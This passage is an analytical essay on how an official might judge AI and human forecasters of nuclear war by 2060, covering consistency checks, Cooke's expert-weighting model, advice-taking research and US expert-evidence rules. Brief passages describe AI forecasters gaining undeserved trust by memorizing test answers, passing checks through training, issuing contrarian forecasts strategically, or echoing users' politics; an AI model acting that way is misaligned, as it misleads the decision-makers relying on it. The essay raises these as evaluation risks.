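Dropping the penalty for inconsistency made no significant difference to accuracy, and GPT-5.1 achieved perfect consistency when instructed to, but with a worse Brier score. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on reading the reasoning behind the forecasts. This makes sense because logic alone can't determine which forecast to change. In the opening example, the forecaster could lower "both" to 15% or raise B to 25% (and A with it), and choosing the better change requires evidence about A and B.

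The smaller model also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, but the official has no outcomes for 2060. Someone could still make a set of forecasts for 2060 perfectly consistent, but these results give little reason to expect that doing so would make them much more accurate.

### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every check and still be wrong about everything. Suppose three forecasters each assume a constant annual risk of nuclear war:

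| Assumed annual risk | Chance of war within 35 years |
|---|---|
| 0.024% | 0.8% |
| 0.24% | 8% |
| 2.4% | 57% |

If each of the three forecasters calculates everything else correctly from its assumption, its forecasts for 2040, 2050 and 2060 will be consistent with one another and with its answers about peace and any combination of events. No bettor could be sure of a profit by betting against any of the forecasters. But at least two of them are badly wrong. A system that slants its answers could also slant them all consistently.

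Current models also make errors that don't show up as inconsistencies. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records from which they had to infer something unstated. One record described what several news sources had reported about whether a factory would close, and how often each source had been right before. In separate conversations, each model estimated the chance of closure, the chance that a certain source was careful, the chance of closure if that source was careful, and the chance of closure if it was careless. The last three estimates imply a value for the first.

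GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct estimate and the implied one. Potash had generated the records from known probabilities and so could also calculate the right answers. Measured in log-odds, these two models' errors were three to four times as large as their inconsistencies. Some of the error came from turning words such as "usually" into numbers, but an official who reads intelligence reports has to do that too.

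Training on the checks could make them even less informative. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to make them more consistent. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including those that compare a question with its opposite or with a reworded version.

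*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against an adversary that searches for new inconsistencies, instead of using a fixed list of checks. This would make the checks harder to pass by memorization. But the adversary would find nothing wrong with the forecaster that assumed an annual risk of 2.4%, because its forecasts are consistent with each other.

Suppose 90% of good long-range forecasters would pass a set of consistency checks, compared with 50% of poor ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that a forecaster is good by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, while failing multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. If developers train all their systems on the checks until 99% of good and poor forecasters alike pass, passing multiplies the odds by 1, so it is no longer evidence that a forecaster is good.

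### Ruling out a forecaster

Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence than passing one, so the official should use the checks mainly to reject forecasters. They could ask for the chance of nuclear war by 2050, the chance by 2060, and the chance of no nuclear war by 2060, and then ask the original question again in different words.

Each question should go into a separate conversation. When Andrews and Sarkar put 14 related questions to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in a single prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. This is a poor test because the model can make its answers fit together when it sees them side by side, though it may be a good way to get a usable set of forecasts. Inconsistency rose severalfold or more when the prompt included certain irrelevant comments, such as a self-confessed novice's hunch that the probability was around 70%.

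The questions should also have the horizon that the official cares about, because a forecaster that is consistent about next week may not be consistent about 2060. GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed loss was about 0.002 per dollar for the next day's share returns, but 0.007 to 0.008 for returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The distant questions had more complicated wording, which might explain some of the difference.

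How much inconsistency to tolerate depends on the decision. If the food reserve is worth building whenever the risk of war is above 5%, it doesn't matter that a forecaster's answers to equivalent questions range from 7% to 9%. If they range from 2% to 9%, the official can't use that forecaster for this decision, however good its record on elections.

### Finding the judgment that matters

The checks can also show which judgment a distant forecast depends on. Suppose the official asks the forecaster about a severe crisis between two nuclear-armed states before 2060. It gives a 60% chance of such a crisis, a 12% chance of nuclear war if there is one, and a 2% chance of war if there isn't. These imply:

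0.60 × 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.08

If the forecaster's direct answer were 3% instead of 8%, at least one of its four estimates would have to be wrong. A gap like this is a useful warning, because for every model that Potash tested, answers with large gaps had at least twice the average error of answers with small ones. But the gap doesn't show whether to trust the direct answer or the one built from its parts. When the two answers differed widely, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

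Even when the numbers agree, the official can change them one at a time. Halving the 60% lowers the overall forecast from 8% to 5%, and halving the 12% lowers it to 4.4%. Halving the 2% lowers it only to 7.6%, so the 2% estimate has little effect on the forecast.

The official can compare the 60% with how often severe crises have occurred since 1945. The 12% is harder to assess, because every such crisis so far has ended without nuclear war. But if the official accepts the other two estimates, they only have to judge whether the chance of war in a crisis is above 7%, the point at which the overall risk passes 5%.

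## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Consistency checks can rule out a bad forecaster, but they don't show how much weight to give each forecaster who passes. The most developed method for setting these weights is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke and others began developing in the 1980s. Analysts have used it with hundreds of expert panels, on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food poisoning. Each expert answers test questions from their own field, called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts also answer the target questions, which nobody can check in time. The analyst then weights each expert's target answers by how well that expert did on the seed questions. The classical model can handle a whole panel, unlike the earlier formula for w, which blends one advisor with a judge.

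### How the weights work

The answer to each test question is a quantity, such as how much ice a glacier lost last year. For each one, the expert gives a 5% quantile (a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below), a median and a 95% quantile. These three numbers divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

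Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. A likelihood-ratio test compares the actual counts with the expected ones:

T = 2 × Σ O × ln(O ÷ E)

Here O is the number of true values that fell in a range and E is the number expected. A range with no true values adds nothing to T. The calibration score, C, is the test's p-value, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation for ten seeds.

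An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score, I, therefore measures how concentrated the expert's answers are:

I = average over the seeds of Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

For each range, p is its probability (5% or 45%) and r is the share of the question's scale it covers. The scale runs from a little below the lowest value anyone gave to a little above the highest, and it always includes the true answer. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a chosen cutoff, and zero otherwise.

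Suppose three experts answer ten test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The true values are 10, 25, 33, 37, 45, 55, 62, 68, 75 and 90. All three give a median of 50 for every question and differ only in how sure they are.

| Expert's 5% and 95% quantiles | True values in the four ranges | T | Calibration score | Information score | Weight, with a cutoff of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
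| 20 and 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 30 and 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 23% |
| 40 and 60 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0% |

The third expert was 90% sure of each of ten ranges, but only two contained the truth. Although that expert's information score is five times the first expert's, the calibration score is so low that the third expert would get less than 0.01% of the weight even without a cutoff.

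The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities for the target using these weights. If the first expert gives a 10% chance that the sea will rise by more than a meter and the second gives 2%, the panel's answer is 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 2%, or about 8%.

The cutoff is there so that experts earn the most weight in the long run by stating their true beliefs. The theory doesn't determine how high it should be. Analysts can use a conventional value such as 0.01, or they can drop the worst-calibrated experts one at a time and keep the panel whose combined answers have the highest C × I.

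### Ice sheets and sea level

Coastal planners need to know how much the sea might rise by 2100, and the largest uncertainty is how much ice Greenland and Antarctica will lose. Physical models of ice sheets are still too limited to settle this. Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues (2019) therefore used the classical model in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*.

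They brought together 22 ice-sheet researchers in 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. The experts discussed the target questions as a group but answered privately. They estimated snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea for each of three ice sheets, at four dates from 2050 to 2300, with warming of either 2°C or 5°C by 2100. They also estimated how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did.

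The researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread a definition. The other 20 had answered 16 test questions. One of an earlier panel's test questions was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. The calibration scores in the supplement by Bamber and colleagues range from 0.52 down to 0.00000001, and only eight experts reached the cutoff of 0.01. Two of those eight received 58% of the weight. Overconfidence seems to have been the usual problem, since the three experts with the best calibration scores had the three lowest information scores.

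The table shows several ways of combining the experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 under 5°C of warming. The figures leave out about 8 cm that would come from ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate.

| Experts included | Weights | Are the processes linked? | Median | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | equal | no | 81 cm | 12 to 177 cm |
| Best two | by performance | no | 51 cm | 1 to 130 cm |
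| Best eight | equal | yes | 46 cm | −1 to 179 cm |
| Best eight | by performance | yes | 43 cm | −1 to 170 cm |

The weights barely mattered among the best eight experts. Leaving out the poor scorers mattered much more, lowering the median by 30 cm between the first two rows. A planner who trusts the method is therefore relying mostly on the seed questions to show which experts to ignore.

The headline results use the eight experts weighted by performance. Including the expansion of warmer seawater, mountain glaciers and other sources, the median total sea-level rise by 2100 is 69 cm with 2°C of warming and 111 cm with 5°C. The 95th percentile with 5°C is 238 cm, so Bamber and colleagues advise planners to consider a rise of more than two meters.

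On the seed questions, the weighted panel had a calibration score of 0.63 and an information score of 0.76, compared with 0.13 and 0.55 for all 20 experts weighted equally. But the researchers had used the same questions to set the weights, so this comparison favors the weighted panel.

An expert can also score well on the seed questions but misunderstand the target question. Four experts had counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that already displaces seawater and so doesn't raise its level. One of the four had a high calibration score and a large weight, and the researchers had to use an ice-sheet model to help correct that expert's answers for Antarctica.

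### Testing the weights on other seeds

A fairer test is to use some seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the panel's combined answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, repeatedly setting the weights on 80% of a study's seeds and scoring on the other 20%. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds.

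On held-out seeds, performance weights had a higher C × I than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the performance-weighted score was typically only 1.4 times the equal-weighted one, compared with 3.4 times on the seeds used to set the weights. Results also varied widely. An earlier ice-sheet panel did 12% worse with performance weights than with equal ones, and a study in San Diego did 56% worse.

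The whole gain came from narrower ranges. On held-out test questions, the performance-weighted panels had about twice the information score of the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because individual experts' calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands. For a planner building a sea wall, however, the loss might outweigh the added information, because ranges that are too narrow could lead to a wall that is too low.

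Other researchers found less benefit. Robert Clemen's preliminary test left out one test question at a time, and performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. A later test of 40 studies by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference between the two. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights.

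One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails to score the combined forecast on it, the first expert seems to have done four times as well and gets 80% of the weight. The combined chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which leaves 32% for the omitted tail. If the analyst leaves out one of the heads instead, the combined forecast gives that head a 32% chance too.

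The example is correct, but it uses a perfectly balanced set of tosses. Averaged over many sets, leaving out one toss correctly estimates how well weights based on nine tosses would predict a tenth. Those weights really are worse than equal weights here, because they respond to noise.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged the method by C × I, the same formula that sets the weights. Holding out seeds doesn't fix this, since Colson and Cooke still used that formula. They cite a larger analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues that also compared medians, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. This is encouraging, but the predictions reuse the seeds of only 62 studies and are far from independent.

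### Do seeds predict targets?

All these tests measure how well performance on some seeds predicts performance on other seeds from the same study. The method's central assumption is that performance on seeds also predicts performance on targets. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely test this, because the targets' true values are seldom observed. Analysts could get closer to such a test by using one kind of seed, such as past measurements, to set the weights and another, such as measurements due in five years, to score the panel.

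#### Subject

Test questions should depend on the same knowledge as the target question. In an early experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens, teachers at a technical institute scored significantly better than its students on technical questions, so test questions can be used to identify expertise in a field. But the field may have to be narrow. In Tetlock's 25-year study, experts on nuclear proliferation beat generalists, while experts on borders did not. So questions about borders would be a poor way to choose a panel on nuclear weapons, even though both subjects belong to international politics.

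#### Horizon

Most test questions concern past data or measurements due soon, while the ice-sheet forecasts ran to 2300. An expert can know exactly how uncertain last year's measurements are without knowing how uncertain the next century is. Expert views on the ice sheets also changed a lot between 2012 and 2018. The 2012 panel gave a 5% to 95% range of 10 to 84 cm by 2100, with about 3.5°C of warming. The 2018 panel gave −5 to 73 cm with 2°C and −1 to 170 cm with 5°C. Bamber and colleagues conclude that the experts had become less certain, even though ice-sheet models had improved. That suggests the 2012 range was too narrow, but the comparison is rough because the panels and questions differed.

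When the target is decades away, the analyst can at least use test questions with several horizons, such as one month, six months and two years. If an expert's ranges contain the truth less often as the horizon lengthens, the analyst should expect them to do even worse at 35 years.

#### Difficulty

If the seed questions are easier than the target question, even an expert with a perfect score on them may be overconfident about the target. Suppose an expert's errors follow a bell curve and their 90% ranges contain the truth for exactly 90% of the seed questions. If their typical error on the target is twice as large as they think, their 90% range for it has only a 59% chance of containing the truth.

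#### Independence

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent. But analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can make many answers wrong at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected as many as 68% when the seeds were related. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

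A simple correction is to multiply T by the effective number of seeds and divide by the actual number. If the ten seeds in the earlier example were equivalent to only six independent ones, the first expert's weight would fall from 77% to 56% and the second's would rise from 23% to 44%. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, then any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent seeds.

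### Seeds for an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster could answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon. That would remove a major limitation of the method, since human experts often have time for only ten or so. But a language model may have memorized the answers, and the classical model's formulas would give it a much higher weight as a result.

Suppose the panel in the earlier example also includes a model that has memorized all ten true values. The model's quantiles are always within 0.1 of the truth. Five true values fall just below its median and five just above, so its calibration score is 0.55. Its information score is 5.3 because its ranges are narrow. It gets 92% of the weight, even though recalling the true values doesn't show that it can forecast. Its calibration score would drop below 0.01 only after more than 50 such seeds, because a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges would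 be very unlikely to contain that many true values without a miss.

Leaked answers were already a problem for the historical tests described earlier, and here they would also distort how much weight each forecast gets. The safest seed questions are about measurements that nobody has made yet. Unpublished data would also work, as would figures released after the model's training ended, provided the model can't search for them. The analyst needs new seed questions for every new version of the model, since a later version may have been trained on the old answers.

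Large seed sets cause a further problem because the calibration score is a p-value. Consider an AI system whose 90% ranges contain the truth 85% of the time, which is fairly good. With 500 seeds, its calibration score would be about 0.007, and a cutoff of 0.01 would exclude it. The second human expert in the example scores 0.10, even though that expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only six times out of ten. To compare them fairly, the analyst must calculate both scores as though both had answered the same number of seeds. Cooke's software already makes this adjustment when some experts skip questions.

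*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the method to language models, weighting them separately for each subject by their performance on seed questions. The weighting helped most when some models were unreliable in particular subjects. When all the models were strong, a simple average or majority vote was competitive. The questions had known answers, so the results don't show whether the weights would work for forecasts.

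*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as a panel of experts to estimate risks. It reports accurate and calibrated estimates on three benchmarks and in three reproductions of studies with human experts. Reproducing a published study is weaker evidence if the models' training data might have included it.

An analyst can also correct one model's ranges instead of weighting several models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends using conformal prediction for this, and collecting at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. In the method's standard form, the analyst calculates how much wider each range needed to be to include the true answer, then widens the model's new ranges by a margin that would have been enough for about 90% of those questions. With only 15 questions, the rule for a 90% range uses the largest of the 15 margins, so one bad miss determines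 the correction. Like the earlier corrections for calibration, this one works only if the target resembles the test questions.

The official would also have to ask about a quantity, such as the year in which two nuclear-armed states first fight a nuclear war. At a risk of 0.24% a year, the 5% quantile is about 21 years away and the median almost 290, so comparable seeds would take far too long to resolve. The official could instead use seeds about factors behind the forecast, such as how many times nuclear-armed states will exchange fire next year, or how many past false alarms a forthcoming release of military records will reveal. These would help the official decide whether to trust an AI system or a human expert on the 60% chance of a severe crisis, but not on the 12% chance that such a crisis would lead to nuclear war.

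## How people and courts weigh an expert whose record lies in another field

Most people who take advice form an impression of the advisor and move some distance toward the advice, rather than calculating weights from seed questions. Psychologists have measured how far people move and found that they often move for bad reasons. Courts worry that jurors will make similar mistakes, so they keep some expert opinions from the jury.

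### How far people move toward advice

In a typical judge–advisor experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate of it, and then gives a revised estimate. The weight of advice measures how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the official first puts the chance of nuclear war before 2060 at 1%, hears 8% from the AI system and settles on 3%. The official has given the advice a weight of (3 − 1) ÷ (8 − 1), or 0.29. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The earlier formula for w gives the weight that would have worked best on resolved questions, so comparing the two shows whether the official gives the advice too little or too much weight.

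People usually give advice too little weight. They tend to move about a third of the way toward the advisor's opinion, even when the advisor is as good as they are and averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's.

Underweighting advice loses little accuracy when the advisor is only as good as the judge. If their errors are independent and of the same typical size, averaging the two estimates cuts the judge's expected squared error by 50%, and moving 30% of the way toward the advisor's estimate still cuts it by 42%. But if the advisor's typical error is a third of the judge's, the best weight on the advice is 0.9, which cuts the squared error by 90%, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 50%. Underweighting therefore loses much more accuracy when the advisor is a superhuman forecaster, at least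 on questions where its skill holds up.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. The official may well behave like the professionals.

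### Advisors who might be biased

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, studied advisors who might have an agenda. In their experiment, a hidden pot contains either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse. In each round, the advisor draws a ball three times, putting it back each time, and recommends a color. The guesser, who can't see the draws, then guesses the pot's main color. The pot stays the same for 10 or 20 rounds. Some advisors earn money when the guesser is right, some when the guesser says blue, and some when the guesser says red. The guesser knows how likely each kind of advisor is, but not which kind is giving the advice.

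A guesser with no other information should always follow the recommendation, because at worst it is useless, but guessers followed possibly biased human advisors only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow an advisor who had just switched colors, which can look like ignorance, and they grew less likely to follow one who kept repeating the same color, which can look like bias. A long-range forecaster could lose trust for either reason. If its forecast fell from 8% to 5% after an arms treaty, people might conclude that the 8% had been uninformed, and if the forecast stayed at 8% for years, they might suspect that it didn't take the news into account.

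In other sessions, the advisor was a computer program. The guessers knew its rules, including how likely it was to be biased and that it made a mistake 10% of the time. Compliance recovered by about 6 percentage points overall, but the standard error was 3.5 points, so this could be chance. The clearest gain was 15 points, for biased advisors, whose recommendations were no better than a coin toss. The guessers trusted advisors more without getting better at choosing which ones to trust. Each condition had only about 20 guessers. Unlike the guessers, the official can't read the rules a language model uses to arrive at 8%.

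Watching the outcomes doesn't always protect people from a manipulative adviser. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, ran seven experiments with 802 people. Over 20 rounds, participants chose which of two advisers to follow when betting on black or white, and saw both recommendations and the result. Both advisers had the same evidence, and one always reported it honestly. The other was honest when chosen, but when it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite of what the evidence suggested. It won more followers than the honest adviser even though it was no more accurate.

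The trick works because an ignored adviser gains nothing by agreeing with the favorite. Suppose black has a 60% chance given the evidence. If both advisers recommend black, the client has no reason to switch. If the ignored adviser recommends white, there is a 40% chance that it will be right and the favorite wrong. A company whose AI forecaster had few users would have a similar reason to publish bold, contrarian forecasts, and if they were about 2060, it wouldn't have to worry about users seeing the misses.

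### Sharing an advisor's politics

In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), American participants had to say which colored shapes were "blaps". No real rule made a shape a blap, so they couldn't judge anyone's answers by reasoning and had to rely on each source's record. After answering, they saw the answer of one of four sources and learned who was right. Between shapes, they answered political questions and saw whether the source agreed with them, which was irrelevant to classifying shapes.

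The four sources were computer programs, though the participants thought they were people. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one source was correct on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%. Each participant saw 20 shape answers from each source. A source with 80% accuracy is about 47 times as likely as one that guesses to get exactly 16 of 20 right, so participants who kept track had good evidence of which sources were accurate.

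Participants then classified 120 new shapes, each time choosing which of two sources to consult. They expected a bonus for performing well. If they had no preference, they would choose each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment | Rated competence at shapes, first experiment (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 |
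| Like-minded, guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 |
| Not like-minded, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 |
| Not like-minded, guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 |

Both accuracy and political agreement affected how participants treated the sources. In the first experiment, they rated the politically like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate source they disagreed with, and consulted it more often (p = 0.038). Like-minded sources were also more likely to get them to change their answers. In the second experiment, the difference in how often they consulted the two was not significant (p = 0.11), but participants in both experiments clearly preferred like-minded sources overall.

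The second stage included only people who could correctly identify the sources that shared their politics (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second), so the researchers may have selected people who paid unusual attention to politics. The result still suggests that an AI system could gain undeserved credit as a forecaster by matching its user's opinions. The official might trust the system's 8% forecast more, for example, after finding its remarks on foreign policy sensible. Conversely, someone who dislikes a system's politics may underrate it even after seeing excellent scores.

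### Guessing what else an AI can do

People often have to infer an AI's abilities from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 of these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other. People also seemed to react more to failures, with a predicted 46% chance of revising after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

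Many of the inferences would be sensible if the model were a person. Anyone who can work out how much of an extra $100 of income a household will spend can surely do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, answered a spending question like this correctly and failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked soccer players as they swapped positions in one question but failed on an almost identical one.

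This unevenness can make a more capable model riskier to rely on. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user discovers this, uses it for nothing else and gets no wrong answers. A second, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve hard problems, assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it equal numbers of problems of all three kinds. A third of its answers are wrong.

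To see how often people would make such mistakes, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the participants' revisions. They used its predictions to score eight models on how well people's confidence would match the models' performance. The score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubt wrong ones, and wrong answers count more for users who need more certainty. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, for users who rely on a model when at least 50% confident in it. It scored worst for users who require 99% confidence, though the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392.

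GPT-4's last place is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. At the 99% setting, the score is close to people's average doubt about a model on the questions it gets wrong. People would doubt GPT-4 slightly less on those questions than they would doubt the other models on theirs. But this average doesn't reflect how many questions each model gets wrong, so GPT-4's users could have been a little too trusting and still have encountered fewer mistakes.

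No one appears to have repeated the test with current models, which fail less often and so give users fewer chances to learn where they fail. The official's inference from elections to nuclear war is also much bolder than one from economics to arithmetic. A person who forecast elections and court rulings very well would probably have sensible views about war, but the same may not be true of a model. Igoe and colleagues found that training a model to discriminate well in two fields of biology barely helped it in a third.

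### Explanations and persuasion

Asking the AI to explain its forecast doesn't reliably help the official. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation is most useful when the person judging it can check part of it. For example, FutureSearch's answer about the US–China treaty gave a date for the verification hardware, which Alexander could compare with his own information. An argument about how leaders will behave in 2050 contains few such facts.

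The official is safer writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when a design made them think for themselves, such as by deciding before they saw the AI's answer, than when it gave them explanations. But people disliked the most effective designs the most.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Competitive debaters learn to argue for whichever side they are given, so a system can surpass them at persuasion without being better at finding the truth. Goldman's warning to novices about polished experts therefore applies even more strongly to AI.

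When an advisor convinces an official of a claim, that is evidence for the claim only if the advisor would have been less likely to convince the official of a false one. Suppose a clumsy advisor convinces the official of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, being convinced should triple the odds that a claim is true (60% ÷ 20%). If a brilliant persuader convinces the official of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, being convinced should multiply the odds by only about 1.06. The persuader may still be honest and well informed, but the official needs other evidence of that.

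### The rules for expert witnesses

In US federal courts, trial judges decide which expert opinions a jury may hear. The main test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the expert's theory or technique, or already has
- whether other experts have reviewed it
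- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how people apply it
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

No single factor is decisive. In its account of the case, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, quotes the Court as saying that trial judges should focus "solely on principles and methodology", not on the expert's conclusions.

The Court qualified this four years later in *General Electric v. Joiner*, because an expert can reach an unsupported conclusion from sound studies. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. It held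 that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" when only the expert's word connects the two.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court applied similar scrutiny to experts who rely on practical experience. A tire analyst had examined a failed tire by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. The Court accepted that such inspections can be reasonable in general, but asked whether this one could reliably show why this particular tire had failed. The official should likewise ask whether a forecaster with a generally excellent record can reliably answer the particular question at hand. The gap between its record and an opinion about nuclear war may be as large as the gap between the mouse studies and the experts' opinion about Joiner's cancer.

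### Evidence from a machine

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony, applies to experts who rely on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial-recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The committee, which Furman chairs, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The original wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's standards, with an exception for basic scientific instruments.

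The public comments, which closed in February 2026, were mixed. According to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad.

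In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule and put off any recommendation. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would usually need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional cases.

As of late 2026, Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is necessary (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin suggests that courts instead extend the hearsay rules, which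 generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover what an AI told them (summarized in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

The rule's draft commentary contains tests that would be useful to the official even if the rule is never adopted. It warns against "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its developers did not intend. Trial judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether independent evaluators have examined it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the court should usually exclude them. But an expert may overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

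### A forecast for 2060 in court and in office

These tests give very different results for the official's two kinds of forecast.

| Test | Forecast of next year's elections | Forecast of nuclear war before 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | yes, within about a year | not before the decision |
| Is the error rate known? | yes, from similar resolved questions | no |
| Are there standards for using the system? | possibly, such as fixed question wording | possibly, in the same way |
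| Has anyone validated it in similar circumstances? | yes | no |
| Can a low error rate make up for a poor explanation? | yes | no, because nobody knows the error rate |
| Is the gap between the data and the opinion small? | usually | no |

A court would probably admit the election forecast if an expert explained the system's record, and exclude the forecast about nuclear war.

A court wouldn't exclude the system's nuclear forecast for its long horizon alone. When a child suffers a permanent injury, courts let economists estimate the wages the child would have earned decades later, because there are good records of how long people live and what they earn. The system's estimate of a 60% chance of a severe crisis might also be admissible, since it draws on several crises since 1945, even if the rest of the forecast is not.

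A court can exclude evidence because the law determines who loses without it. Joiner had to prove that PCBs contributed to his cancer, so without his experts' testimony he was likely to lose. The official has no such default. An official who disregards the 8% must still decide whether to build a food reserve, and not building one amounts to treating the risk as too low to justify the cost. The official's private estimate of 1% would fail the same tests as the 8%.

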